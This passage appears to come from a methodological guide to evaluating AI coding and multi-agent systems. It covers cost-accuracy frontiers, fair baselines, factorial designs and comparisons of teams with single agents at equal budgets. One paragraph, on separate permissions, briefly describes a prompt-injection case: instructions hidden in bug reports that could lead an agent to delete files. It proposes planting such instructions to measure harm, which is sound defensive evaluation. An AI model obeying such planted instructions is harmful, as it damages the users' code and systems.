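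Kapoor and colleagues plotted each agent's accuracy against its cost and drew the *Pareto frontier*, the line through the agents with the best accuracy for their cost. They made the line convex because a user can split tasks between two agents. In the example study, the single agent costs $2 per run and solves 60% of tasks, while the team costs $6 and solves 64%. A user who sends half the tasks to each would pay $4 per run on average and solve 62%. A third system that costs $4 and solves 61% is therefore not on the frontier, even though neither the single agent nor the team beats it on both cost and accuracy.

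Developers can also design for lower cost. Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that used fewer tokens on a question-answering task while maintaining accuracy. The prompts they found reduced the cost per use by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

Several of the same researchers later built a leaderboard that records the cost of every run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. In one comparison, a nine-fold difference in cost came with a two-point difference in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues advise reporting input and output tokens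 as well as dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

More recent work considers cost while agents are being developed. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) optimizes harnesses for both quality and cost. *DeltaSelect* (2026) limits the cost of testing by choosing a small set of tasks that fits a budget. It also reports score and cost for each configuration, so a developer can adopt a change that saves money without improving the score.

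### Open models and human experts

A commercial model can change or disappear, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Baltes and colleagues therefore require benchmarking studies to include an open model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. They recommend including one in most other studies where the researcher chooses the model.

Open models often trail the best commercial ones, so results with them may reveal little about the systems people want to use. This is the usual objection to testing open models, and it has some force because the effect of a design can depend on the model. In Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, a researcher who tested only the weakest Qwen model would have overestimated what OpenCode adds to the strongest. That is a reason to test a commercial model as well, not to leave out the open one. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge the performance gap and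 ask reviewers not to penalize authors for it. Open models don't always trail, either. On the scientific tasks of Wiedmann and colleagues, the open Qwen3.5-397B scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost less at list prices.

A baseline from *human experts* helps readers interpret an agent's score. A success rate of 64% is close to expert level if experienced developers solve 65% of the same tasks, but far below it if they solve 95%. The comparison depends on who the people are and how long they have. Maintainers know their own code, while a skilled outsider may spend an hour finding the right file. Researchers often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit.

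*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks researchers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time allowed and any important differences from the AI's test. If a human baseline is not feasible, the researcher should explain why and provide another point of reference, such as expert judgement. For the example study, having a few developers attempt a random sample of the 200 bugs would be a reasonable compromise.

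### Conditions for a fair comparison

A baseline rules out an explanation only if it gets the same information, tools, time and tuning effort as the system it is compared with, except where the claim is about one of these.

*Information* includes everything in the prompts. Suppose the planner's instructions in the example study mention that many bugs come from unusual inputs. The single agent needs that advice too, or the study may credit teamwork with the effect of a hint. Even text without useful advice can change the result. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether telling a coding agent about its token limit helps. They ran 136 repair tasks four times under each condition, with the same limit enforced:

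| Added to the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% |
| A sentence stating the token limit | 57.9% |
| An unrelated sentence of similar length | 60.7% |

Stating the limit seems to help by 4.4 points compared with adding no text, but it makes no clear difference compared with the unrelated sentence, which serves as a *placebo* (−2.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo, and its content may have had an effect because it told the agent that the task was part of an automated evaluation. The experiment also used a simple harness and short programs. But it shows that a new prompt needs to be compared with other text of similar length.

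*Tools* can matter more than the design under study. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave one model a tool that scored its current answer, its average score rose from 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 matches a specialist. Asking agents to check their work had almost no effect. If a multi-agent team's reviewer can run the project's tests and the single-agent baseline can't, the team may score higher because of the tests.

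*Time* is harder to equalize because a common limit may restrict one design more than another. With Qwen3.7-Max on bug-fixing tasks, Hu and colleagues recorded an average of 72 tool calls in 37 steps for OpenCode and 42 calls in 44 steps for mini-SWE-agent. The same step limit would therefore allow OpenCode more tool calls. The effect of a time limit depends on the hardware, and a token limit can hurt a design that rereads its history. The researcher should limit whichever resource the claim concerns and report the others. Matching the token budget is especially important for teams of agents.

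*Tuning effort* is easy to overlook. If a researcher spends a month improving the multi-agent team's prompts but runs the single agent as downloaded, the comparison partly measures that month of work. Both systems should get the same number of revisions on the same development tasks, which should be separate from the 200 test tasks. If the methods are too different to tune in the same way, the researcher can follow *ParetoSaddler* and report how often each method was able to test itself.

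### One change at a time or all combinations

Once the comparison is fair, the researcher may want to know which part of the team is responsible for its lead. An *ablation* removes one component and repeats the evaluation with everything else fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an ablation's result depends on the configuration from which the component was removed. A *full factorial design* runs every combination of the settings, so it can also reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one setting depends on another.

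Suppose the researcher tests the example study's coder with and without the planner and the reviewer. The coder alone is the single agent, and the success rates (invented) are:

| | No reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 60% | 64% |
| Planner | 64% | 64% |

In an ablation, the full team scores 64%. Removing only the planner or only the reviewer leaves the score at 64%, but removing both lowers it to 60%. Either role is enough, perhaps because both catch the same mistakes. Without testing the team with both roles removed, a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

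*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures an interaction as the actual result minus the result expected from adding up the separate effects. Here the planner and the reviewer each add 4 points on their own, so the interaction is 64 − (60 + 4 + 4) = −4. With three or more settings, this difference also includes the pairwise interactions, so it doesn't show which settings are responsible.

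Adding components one at a time can also mislead. If the planner and the reviewer added four points together but nothing separately, each would seem useless when added to the coder alone. Removing either from the full team would lower the score by four points, so summing the two drops would overstate their joint contribution as eight points.

Some interactions are small. Nabi and colleagues also tested their agent without an enforced limit. Stating a limit raised success by 2.9 points without enforcement and by 4.4 points with it, an interaction of 1.5 points. Testing one change at a time would have given much the same results.

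In Hu and colleagues' study of harness components, the separate effects did not sum to the combined effect. On ProgramBench with Qwen3.7-Max, better file tools alone raised the score by 4.57 points, specialized helper agents alone raised it by 5.91, and compressing the agent's history alone lowered it by 4.86. All the components together raised it by 7.37. They tested only each component alone and all of them together, so their results can't show which components interact, or whether the complete harness would do better without compression.

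### Five settings varied together

The most extensive factorial study of agents so far is the one by Wiedmann and colleagues, from October 2026. Each of its four tasks supplied a published specialist model, and a coding agent had to work out whether and how to use it. The tasks were estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, identifying promoters (DNA regions that control genes) and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The study varied five settings, which it calls axes:

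- *information*: nothing beyond the task, the name of the relevant specialist model, instructions for calling it, or a full recipe
- *reasoning*: none, reasoning that the harness discards after each step, or reasoning that it keeps
- *verification*: four levels, from no request to check the answer to an instruction not to submit without convincing evidence
- *budget*: 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- *model*: three sizes of Qwen3.5

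This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The main experiment ran each configuration five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. At list prices, the tokens cost about $2,000.

To make scores comparable, the study measures how much of the gap between the agent's own model and the specialist the agent closes:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

S is the agent's score, B is the score of its model alone, and R is the specialist's score. In RNA folding, B was 0 and R was 0.735, so the agents' average score of 0.628 gives G = 0.85. The measure excludes the astronomy questions, because the specialist scored lower than the model alone, and runs that timed out, because they have no score.

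For each setting, Wiedmann and colleagues took the difference in average G between its best and worst levels and divided it by the standard deviation among repeated runs of the same configuration:

| Setting | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
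| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on every task and ranked first in at least 99% of resamples of the data. It also reduced cost and made the agents' predictions of their own scores more accurate.

This ranking depends partly on which levels were tested. The information setting runs from no help to a complete recipe, while the model setting covers three sizes from one family. A wider range of models or a budget of one minute could have produced a different order. The result is good evidence that withholding information can reduce performance more than using a smaller model does, but not that information matters more in general.

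The effect of extra time depended on the other settings. In redshift estimation, agents with no added information did worse with more time. Their average R², a measure of fit that is 0 for always guessing the mean, fell from −0.43 with 5 minutes to −0.71 with 20. For agents given instructions for calling the specialist, it rose from −0.61 to −0.38. For agents given the full recipe, it was 0.75 regardless of the time limit. Agents without guidance may use the extra time to pursue a wrong approach further.

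The time budget also interacted with model size. Going from 5 to 20 minutes lowered average G by 0.067 for the smallest model and raised it by 0.025 for the largest. Some of the drop is a selection effect, because a longer budget lets weak runs finish and enter the average. When Wiedmann and colleagues kept only configurations with at least three finished runs under every budget, the smallest model's drop disappeared. Of the three tasks, only RNA folding showed a statistically clear interaction between budget and model, and only promoter prediction showed one between budget and information. The largest interaction was between information and model.

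Among runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained 53.9% of the variance in G, and differences between configurations explained the other 46.1%. Across all four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs and ran out of time in others. A comparison based on one run per configuration could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

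Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. Information again ranked first with the open-weight Step-3.7-Flash. With Claude Sonnet 5, budget ranked first, with effects of 1.59 to 1.88 across the three tasks, compared with 0.52 to 1.68 for information. Information also ranked first in a smaller version with two medical tasks, but that version used only the Qwen models. The order of the settings therefore seems to carry over to new tasks better than to new models. The full grid also covers only two scientific fields and leaves out memory and teams of agents. The results are not enough to predict whether a planner helps with bugs, but they show that the answer may change with the model and the time limit.

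### The same model in three harnesses

A factorial design can also be small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which found the 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, crosses three harnesses with two models. Each combination had one run on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
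|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

On the face of it, Goose does nearly the same work as the other two for a fraction of the cost.

The evidence for both halves of this conclusion is weak. The largest gap in pass rates, 8 points with MiniMax, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18, so the data are compatible with a large disadvantage for Goose. In four of the six combinations, the paper's count of solved tasks is also one or two lower than its pass rates imply, and each task changes the pass rate by two points.

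The token counts come from the harnesses, which report them in different ways. With Qwen, Goose's figures average about 750 tokens per turn. That is very little for an agent that sends its instructions and history to the model at every turn, so Goose may not be counting all the repeated text. The true gap could be much smaller than 40-fold, but checking it would require token counts from the model provider's bills.

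The harnesses also had different limits. All three had a 15-minute limit, but Goose and OpenHands-SDK also stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no setting for limiting turns. The paper treats this difference as part of what it compares, which is reasonable for a buyer choosing among finished products. A researcher who wants to know why one harness solves more tasks would need to give all three the same limits.

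### When the full grid costs too much

Wiedmann and colleagues could afford their grid because it had only four tasks. Running 432 configurations five times each on 200 tasks would cost $864,000 at the example study's price of $2 per run, so most studies have to leave some configurations out.

The first settings to stop varying are those the claim isn't about. For their medical tasks, Wiedmann and colleagues fixed reasoning and verification, which had mattered little, and varied only the other three settings. This reduced the grid from 432 configurations to 36. Testing two levels per setting instead of three or four also makes the grid much smaller, but it can miss an effect that rises and then falls.

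If several settings must stay, a *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components that can each be on or off, and runs eight of the 16 combinations. In those eight, the fourth component is on exactly when an odd number of the other three are on. This keeps the average effect of each component separate from all interactions between pairs. But each pair's interaction is mixed with another pair's, so an interaction between the first two components looks the same as one between the last two. It is sensible to check any partial design by running the combination that the average effects predict will be best, as this study did because that combination was not among its eight.

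Another way to save is to run fewer tasks. To compare harnesses, Hu and colleagues ran every configuration on the same random samples of 300 bug-fixing tasks and 70 program-writing tasks. *DeltaSelect* instead uses earlier runs to find the tasks that are most informative about changes between configurations. That suits a developer who tests changes every week, but not the example study, which needs a random sample. Cutting the number of repeated runs is riskier because results vary so much between runs of the same configuration.

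The example study has only two roles to vary, so the researcher can afford to test all four combinations. If the two-role teams cost $4 per run (also an invented figure), one full pass of the four configurations costs 200 × ($2 + $4 + $4 + $6) = $3,200, twice the cost of comparing only the single agent and the full team. For the extra $1,600, the researcher could find out whether a cheaper team with one fewer role does as well as the full team.

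## Comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent

Testing all four combinations of roles would show which roles add to the score. But every team in the example study uses more tokens than the single agent, and a simpler system could use those extra tokens too. Suppose the single agent attempts each bug three times, each time from a clean repository. One more model call, the *selector*, then reads the three patches and picks one. This arrangement uses as many tokens as the full team and solves 66% of the tasks (another invented figure), compared with 64% for the team.

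A user who switches from a single attempt to the team still gains 4 points. That gain is not evidence that dividing the work among roles helps, because using the same number of tokens for repeated attempts helps more.

### Separating the causes of a team's gain

A team may score higher because its members coordinate well. It may also draw more samples, think for longer, have more tools, spread its work over more context or have better prompts. Each of these other causes needs a comparison arm that gives the single agent the same advantage:

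| Possible cause | Comparison arm |
|---|---|
| More samples | Several independent attempts by the single agent, with a vote or a selector |
| More thinking | One attempt with the team's whole budget and an instruction to keep checking |
| More tools | A single agent with every tool that any team member has |
| Longer total context | A single agent that saves notes and restarts with an empty context when it runs out of space |
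| Better prompts | A single agent whose prompt contains the instructions for all the roles |
| Coordination | The same team, with irrelevant text in place of its messages |

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing teams with single agents, distinguishes between more samples, more thinking and more agents by what each model call reads. A *thread* is a series of calls that read only the task and the thread's own earlier outputs. Several one-call threads combined by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, count as more samples. One long thread counts as more thinking. If any call reads another thread's output, the system counts as using more agents.

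By this definition, even the selector in the example study involves a little communication, since it is a model that reads all three attempts. A majority vote would avoid this, but it only works when answers can match exactly, and two correct patches rarely have the same text. For open-ended results like these, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team against this arrangement of independent attempts and one final call. The selector must not see the benchmark's hidden tests, or the arm would measure pass@3.

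The last arm in the table is a placebo. PACE replaces each message with one from a different task, cut or repeated to the same length, so the agents still make the same calls and read about as much text. In bug repair, a plan for a different bug could mislead the coder, so the real team might beat the placebo only because the wrong plans do harm. Deleting the messages avoids this problem but shortens the context, so both versions are worth running.

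### The example study at equal cost

The invented figures split the team's gain over one attempt into two parts:

64 − 60 = (66 − 60) + (64 − 66)

The extra attempts account for 6 points of the gain, and using a team instead of extra attempts accounts for −2. This split is arithmetic and does not prove what caused the gain. Three attempts and a selector are only one way for a single agent to spend the token budget, and a better selector might reach 68%. Sampling error aside, the team therefore trails the best single-agent alternative with the same budget by at least 2 points. The sampling error is considerable, however, because 2 points are only four tasks.

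The comparison also changes the advice to a buyer. If the three attempts and the selector cost $6 per bug, as the team does, each additional repair costs $67 ($4/0.06), less than the $80 it is worth. Each additional repair from the team costs $100.

A similar reversal occurred in a study of debate by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single run scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a majority vote over five samples scored 74.7%. The five samples were the debaters' own first answers, so the agents would have done better on average by voting without debating.

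### Choosing which budget to match

PACE tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. A team and a single agent can't use equal amounts of all six, so the researcher has to choose which ones to match, preferably before seeing any results.

Whether the comparison matches model calls or tokens can change which system wins. Suppose the team solves 64% of tasks. It makes 60 model calls per task, while one attempt by the single agent takes 30, but the team uses three times as many tokens because its calls read longer texts. Matching calls gives the single agent about two attempts. If it solves 63% with two attempts and a selector, the team wins by one point. Matching tokens gives the single agent three attempts, and if that raises its score to 66%, the team loses by two points.

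Matching money usually gives a similar result to matching tokens when both systems use the same model. The results can differ if the team uses a cheaper model for some roles, or if the provider discounts text it has recently processed, since a team may reread such text often. Matching time favours the system that can run more of its work in parallel. In the example study, the three attempts can run side by side, while the coder has to wait for the planner and the reviewer for the coder.

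A study can match one resource and leave a large gap in another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, according to the paper's figures. Another passage in the paper describes total tokens as matched.

Equal limits do not guarantee equal use either. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both kinds of system the same cap on thinking tokens. With a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 250 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 500 as a team. Under PACE, a researcher who claims that a team is better needs a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resource as the team. To rule out an advantage for the team, the researcher needs only a baseline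 that did equally well while using no more than the team. The single agent's low token use therefore does not weaken a result in its favour, but it would have made a win for the team hard to interpret.

For debates, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives how many independent samples cost the same number of tokens. With K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads the others' messages from the previous round, the number is

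k = KT + (T − 1)·K(K − 1)·r

where r is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer rather than the prompt. The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the messages that the agents read. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23. A comparison with five samples, one per agent, would give the single agent less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

The mix of tasks can also affect whether a single agent or a team uses fewer tokens. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition for multi-agent systems that help to maintain industrial equipment. Questions about forecasting models used about 35,000 tokens each, while tasks about maintenance work orders used about 244,000. Suppose that a single agent used these amounts, and that a team used three times as many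 tokens on forecasting questions but a quarter fewer on work orders. If three-quarters of the tasks were forecasting questions, the single agent would use fewer tokens per task, at 87,000 compared with the team's 125,000. If three-quarters were work orders, the team would use fewer, at 164,000 compared with 192,000.

The team's savings in this illustration are invented, but the sevenfold difference between task types is real. Costs also varied widely between runs, and the most expensive tenth of runs used 42.5% of all tokens. A researcher should therefore report cost separately for each type of task and weight each type by how often it occurs in the population the claim covers.

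### Results at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested teams on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of the director of a particular film. They used two question sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, with four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The single agent answered in one call with the whole thinking budget. Five kinds of team divided the same budget among their members. In the sequential team, which most resembles a single agent, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order and pass their results on, and a final call writes the answer. Average accuracy over all models and questions was:

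| Thinking-token cap | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

On average, the teams lead only at a cap of 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela set aside because it is too little for useful reasoning. The single agent had the highest average at every larger cap they tested, though at 10,000 tokens it led debate by less than a point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 tokens, however, debate beat the single agent by 47.0% to 41.9%. Telling the single agent to analyse the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of that gap.

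The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect these results. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing C cannot add information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone who has C could also generate M from it and then decide exactly as the team does. The lowest error rate achievable with C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable with M.

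The argument depends on strong assumptions. The messages must come from C alone, so no team member may learn anything from a tool or document that the single agent lacks. The single agent must also make perfect use of its context, which real models don't. The theorem compares the best possible decisions, while a real model may need several calls to work out what its context already implies. The theorem rules out one explanation for a team's success, that discussing shared information creates more of it, but it does not predict which system will score higher.

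Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps filters out some of the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what agents encounter in practice, reduced the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

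PACE, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, is broader but has weaker data. It draws on 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Teams beat a single pass by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer led when the baseline could combine several samples. Across 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so this average does not represent the whole literature. The deficit was only 1.2 points against budget-matched baselines, and those comparisons come from just two studies, one by Tran and Kiela and the other by Kim and colleagues.

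PACE also includes a new experiment, mostly with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 multiple-choice questions, a debate among five copies scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in the vote's favor to 3.5 points in the debate's, so either method could be more accurate. Debate did make the copies more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five ended up with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

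In a second task, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence, so communication could in principle add information. The debate chose the right candidate in 18.2% of 200 cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote among independent agents with the same partial views and almost the same number of tokens. This large gain over a matched baseline meant little because the baseline was so poor. The placebo debate, with messages from unrelated cases, scored 24.8%, and guessing among the four candidates would score 25%. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. The agents in the debate had mostly failed to share what they knew.

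The best evidence for a team at a matched budget comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*. Their system designs a new team for each task. It starts with several existing designs, runs them, and has a model revise or combine them in light of the results. A model acting as judge then picks the best design. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| System | Tokens | Solved |
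|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| Single agent, repeated in a loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Best of 6 attempts, with a selector | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Best of 10 attempts, with a selector | 40 million | 37.8% |
| EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |

More thinking in a loop did not raise the score here, and more samples raised it by about four points. EvoMAS scored 4.9 points higher than ten attempts and used fewer tokens, which satisfies PACE's rule for claiming a gain, at least on tokens.

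The gain may still not come from coordination. By default, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, designs the teams and writes their prompts, while the single agent gets no such help. EvoMAS also keeps successful designs and notes from earlier tasks, while the baselines start each task from scratch. Hu and colleagues report that their method beats the baselines even without this memory, so memory doesn't fully explain the gain. The newer model's help still might, because the study doesn't include a single agent whose prompt that model revises for each task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 both designing the teams and doing the work, EvoMAS solved 79.1% of tasks and a looped single agent 71.4%, each using 31 million tokens. This comparison removes the advantage of a stronger designer, but it omits best-of-10 sampling, which was the stronger baseline with the older model.

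When a system searches through many designs, the one it selects can also appear better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 team designs that had no real advantage. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure that chose a design and tested it separately. The same risk arises when a researcher tries several role prompts by hand and reports the best.

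### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran the largest comparison across different kinds of work, with 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five designs. Besides the single agent, there were four types of team. *Independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs. In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks it. *Decentralized* agents discuss the problem with each other, and a *hybrid* team combines an orchestrator with some discussion. Averaged over the models, the single agent and the best of the four teams scored:

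| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

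Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results favours the teams, so the small gains may be due to chance. The gain in finance and the loss in PlanCraft are far too large to be due to chance.

The recorded runs suggest that the two differ because the finance questions divide more naturally than the PlanCraft tasks. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. On a finance question, one agent can read the news about a merger while others study company filings and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings.

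Even in finance, most of the gain did not require the agents to talk to each other. The independent agents improved on the single agent by 57% in relative terms, compared with 80.8% for the centralized team, so about 20 of the 28 points gained came without any discussion or checking. The teams also used more tokens, so a single agent with several attempts and a selector might have achieved much of the same gain, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

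They also derive a rule of thumb: when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. WorkBench is an exception, where teams brought a small gain even though the single agent was above the threshold. The evidence from the two coding benchmarks is also weak, because each configuration ran on only 20 tasks. If a single agent does badly on those tasks by chance, it will seem to benefit from a team, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

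The example study's single agent solves 60%, so the rule predicts little or no gain from a team. The SWE-bench result is consistent with that prediction, but a one-point difference on such small samples is also compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss.

### What matching tokens leaves out

Defenders of multi-agent designs object that comparisons at equal token use ignore the reasons people build teams of agents. Teams can work in parallel, handle material too long for one context, and give each member only the permissions it needs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concedes that the audit did not test parallel tooling or sandboxed execution (running code in an isolated environment).

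*Speed* is an advantage of teams when the work can be divided and someone is waiting for the result. If three agents read three company filings at once, the answer may arrive in a third of the time for the same number of tokens, but a table of success rates does not show this. Teams can also be slow, as Patel and colleagues found that tasks requiring several specialist agents had a fixed coordination delay, which did not show up in token counts. A study that claims a speed advantage should compare success rates within a deadline and let the single agent make its attempts in parallel too.

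The argument from *context limits* has some support from Tran and Kiela's experiment with damaged text. A token budget also does not measure how much text a model can use at once. A single agent with a budget of three million tokens may still lose track of a requirement it read two million tokens ago. A fair test would compare the multi-agent system with a single agent that saves notes and restarts, on tasks long enough to fill the single agent's context. Short bug repairs would not test this argument, because neither system is likely to fill its context.

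*Separate permissions* help with safety more than accuracy. A planner that reads bug reports from strangers can work without permission to edit files, so an instruction hidden in a report cannot make it delete anything directly. The planner could still pass the instruction on to the coder. To measure the benefit, a researcher could plant such instructions in some reports, count the harmful actions, and compare the result with a single agent that needs approval for every edit. A team may be the better product if it prevents most of the harm, even if its bug-fix rate is two percentage points lower.

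The objection is therefore right that a success rate at equal token use can't support every claim about a team. A claim about speed or safety needs its own outcome measure and baseline. But the objection doesn't justify comparing a team that uses many tokens with a single attempt that uses few. The example study claims that teamwork repairs more bugs, so comparing success rates at equal token use tests that claim fairly.

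### Building the arms and describing the team

Zeng and colleagues wanted to compare ways of dividing up software development and first tried two existing multi-agent frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT. These had such rigid tools that the agents could not freely run shell commands, which hurt their work on complex tasks. A comparison with a modern single agent would have measured this handicap along with the division of labour. They therefore built all their systems on one foundation, the open-source SWE-agent, with the same tools and a limit of 200 steps. On 50 software projects, the average share of requirements that each system implemented was:

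| System | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Developer and tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, developer and tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

The two-role team beat the single agent with one model and lost to it with the other, so a study using either model alone would have given a misleadingly simple answer. Adding a designer made results worse with both models. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer followed the design document even where it departed from the requirements. If so, the problem was how the roles passed on information, and a different handoff might have avoided it.

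A common framework can still favour one arm. SWE-agent began as a single-agent system, so its tools may suit one agent better than several. The researcher should also give general improvements to every arm. In the industrial competition, Patel and colleagues found that the best entries for executing plans mostly added safeguards, such as fallbacks and cleaning up bad outputs, rather than new team designs. If only the team in the example study retries after a malformed tool call, the retries may explain its lead.

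Readers need to know a team's *topology* (who can send messages to whom) and its message rules, as well as how many agents it has. The message rules cover whether agents pass on full histories or summaries, how many rounds they have, who can overrule whom, what each agent remembers between rounds and what ends the run. In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, for example, the final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A reader who assumed a vote would take those teams' poor results as evidence against sampling in general.

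Which messages the agents read also affects what counts as a fair baseline. In the debate with five agents and three rounds, the equal-cost baseline had 23 samples when each agent read only the others' latest messages. It would need 30 samples if each agent reread all messages from every earlier round, including its own.

### Counting team runs

The unit of analysis is the whole team's attempt at one task. In the example study, one full pass by the team gives 200 observations, even though three agents took part in each. The planner, coder and reviewer work on the same bug and react to each other, so their outputs are not independent evidence of how often the team succeeds. Counting them as 600 observations would shrink the standard error of the team's success rate from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points without adding information. The single agent's three attempts and selector also count as one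 run, because together they deliver one patch.

The same unit, the team run, applies to costs and failures. A run's cost includes rejected drafts, repeated messages and members' unused work. If the reviewer crashes and the team delivers nothing, the run has failed, even if the coder's patch was good.

If a team of agents learns from one task to the next, the researcher has to repeat the whole sequence of tasks, each time with an empty memory and a new task order. Repeating single tasks does not capture how earlier tasks affect later ones. EvoMAS, for example, adds its best design for each task to the pool from which it draws later designs, so an early success can affect hundreds of later runs. Hu and colleagues repeated the sequence with 11 task orders and found a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

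## Planning the number of tasks and repeated runs

In one full pass of the example study, the team solves 128 bugs and the single agent solves 120. If the researcher ran both systems again, the counts would change. With the invented variances used below, the single agent would tie or beat the team in about one repetition in nine, even though the team's true solve rate on these bugs is 4 percentage points higher. The researcher therefore has to decide before the experiment starts how many tasks to use and how many times to run each one.

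### Where the variation comes from

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a program then draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, but agent runs still differ for reasons unrelated to the draw, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*.

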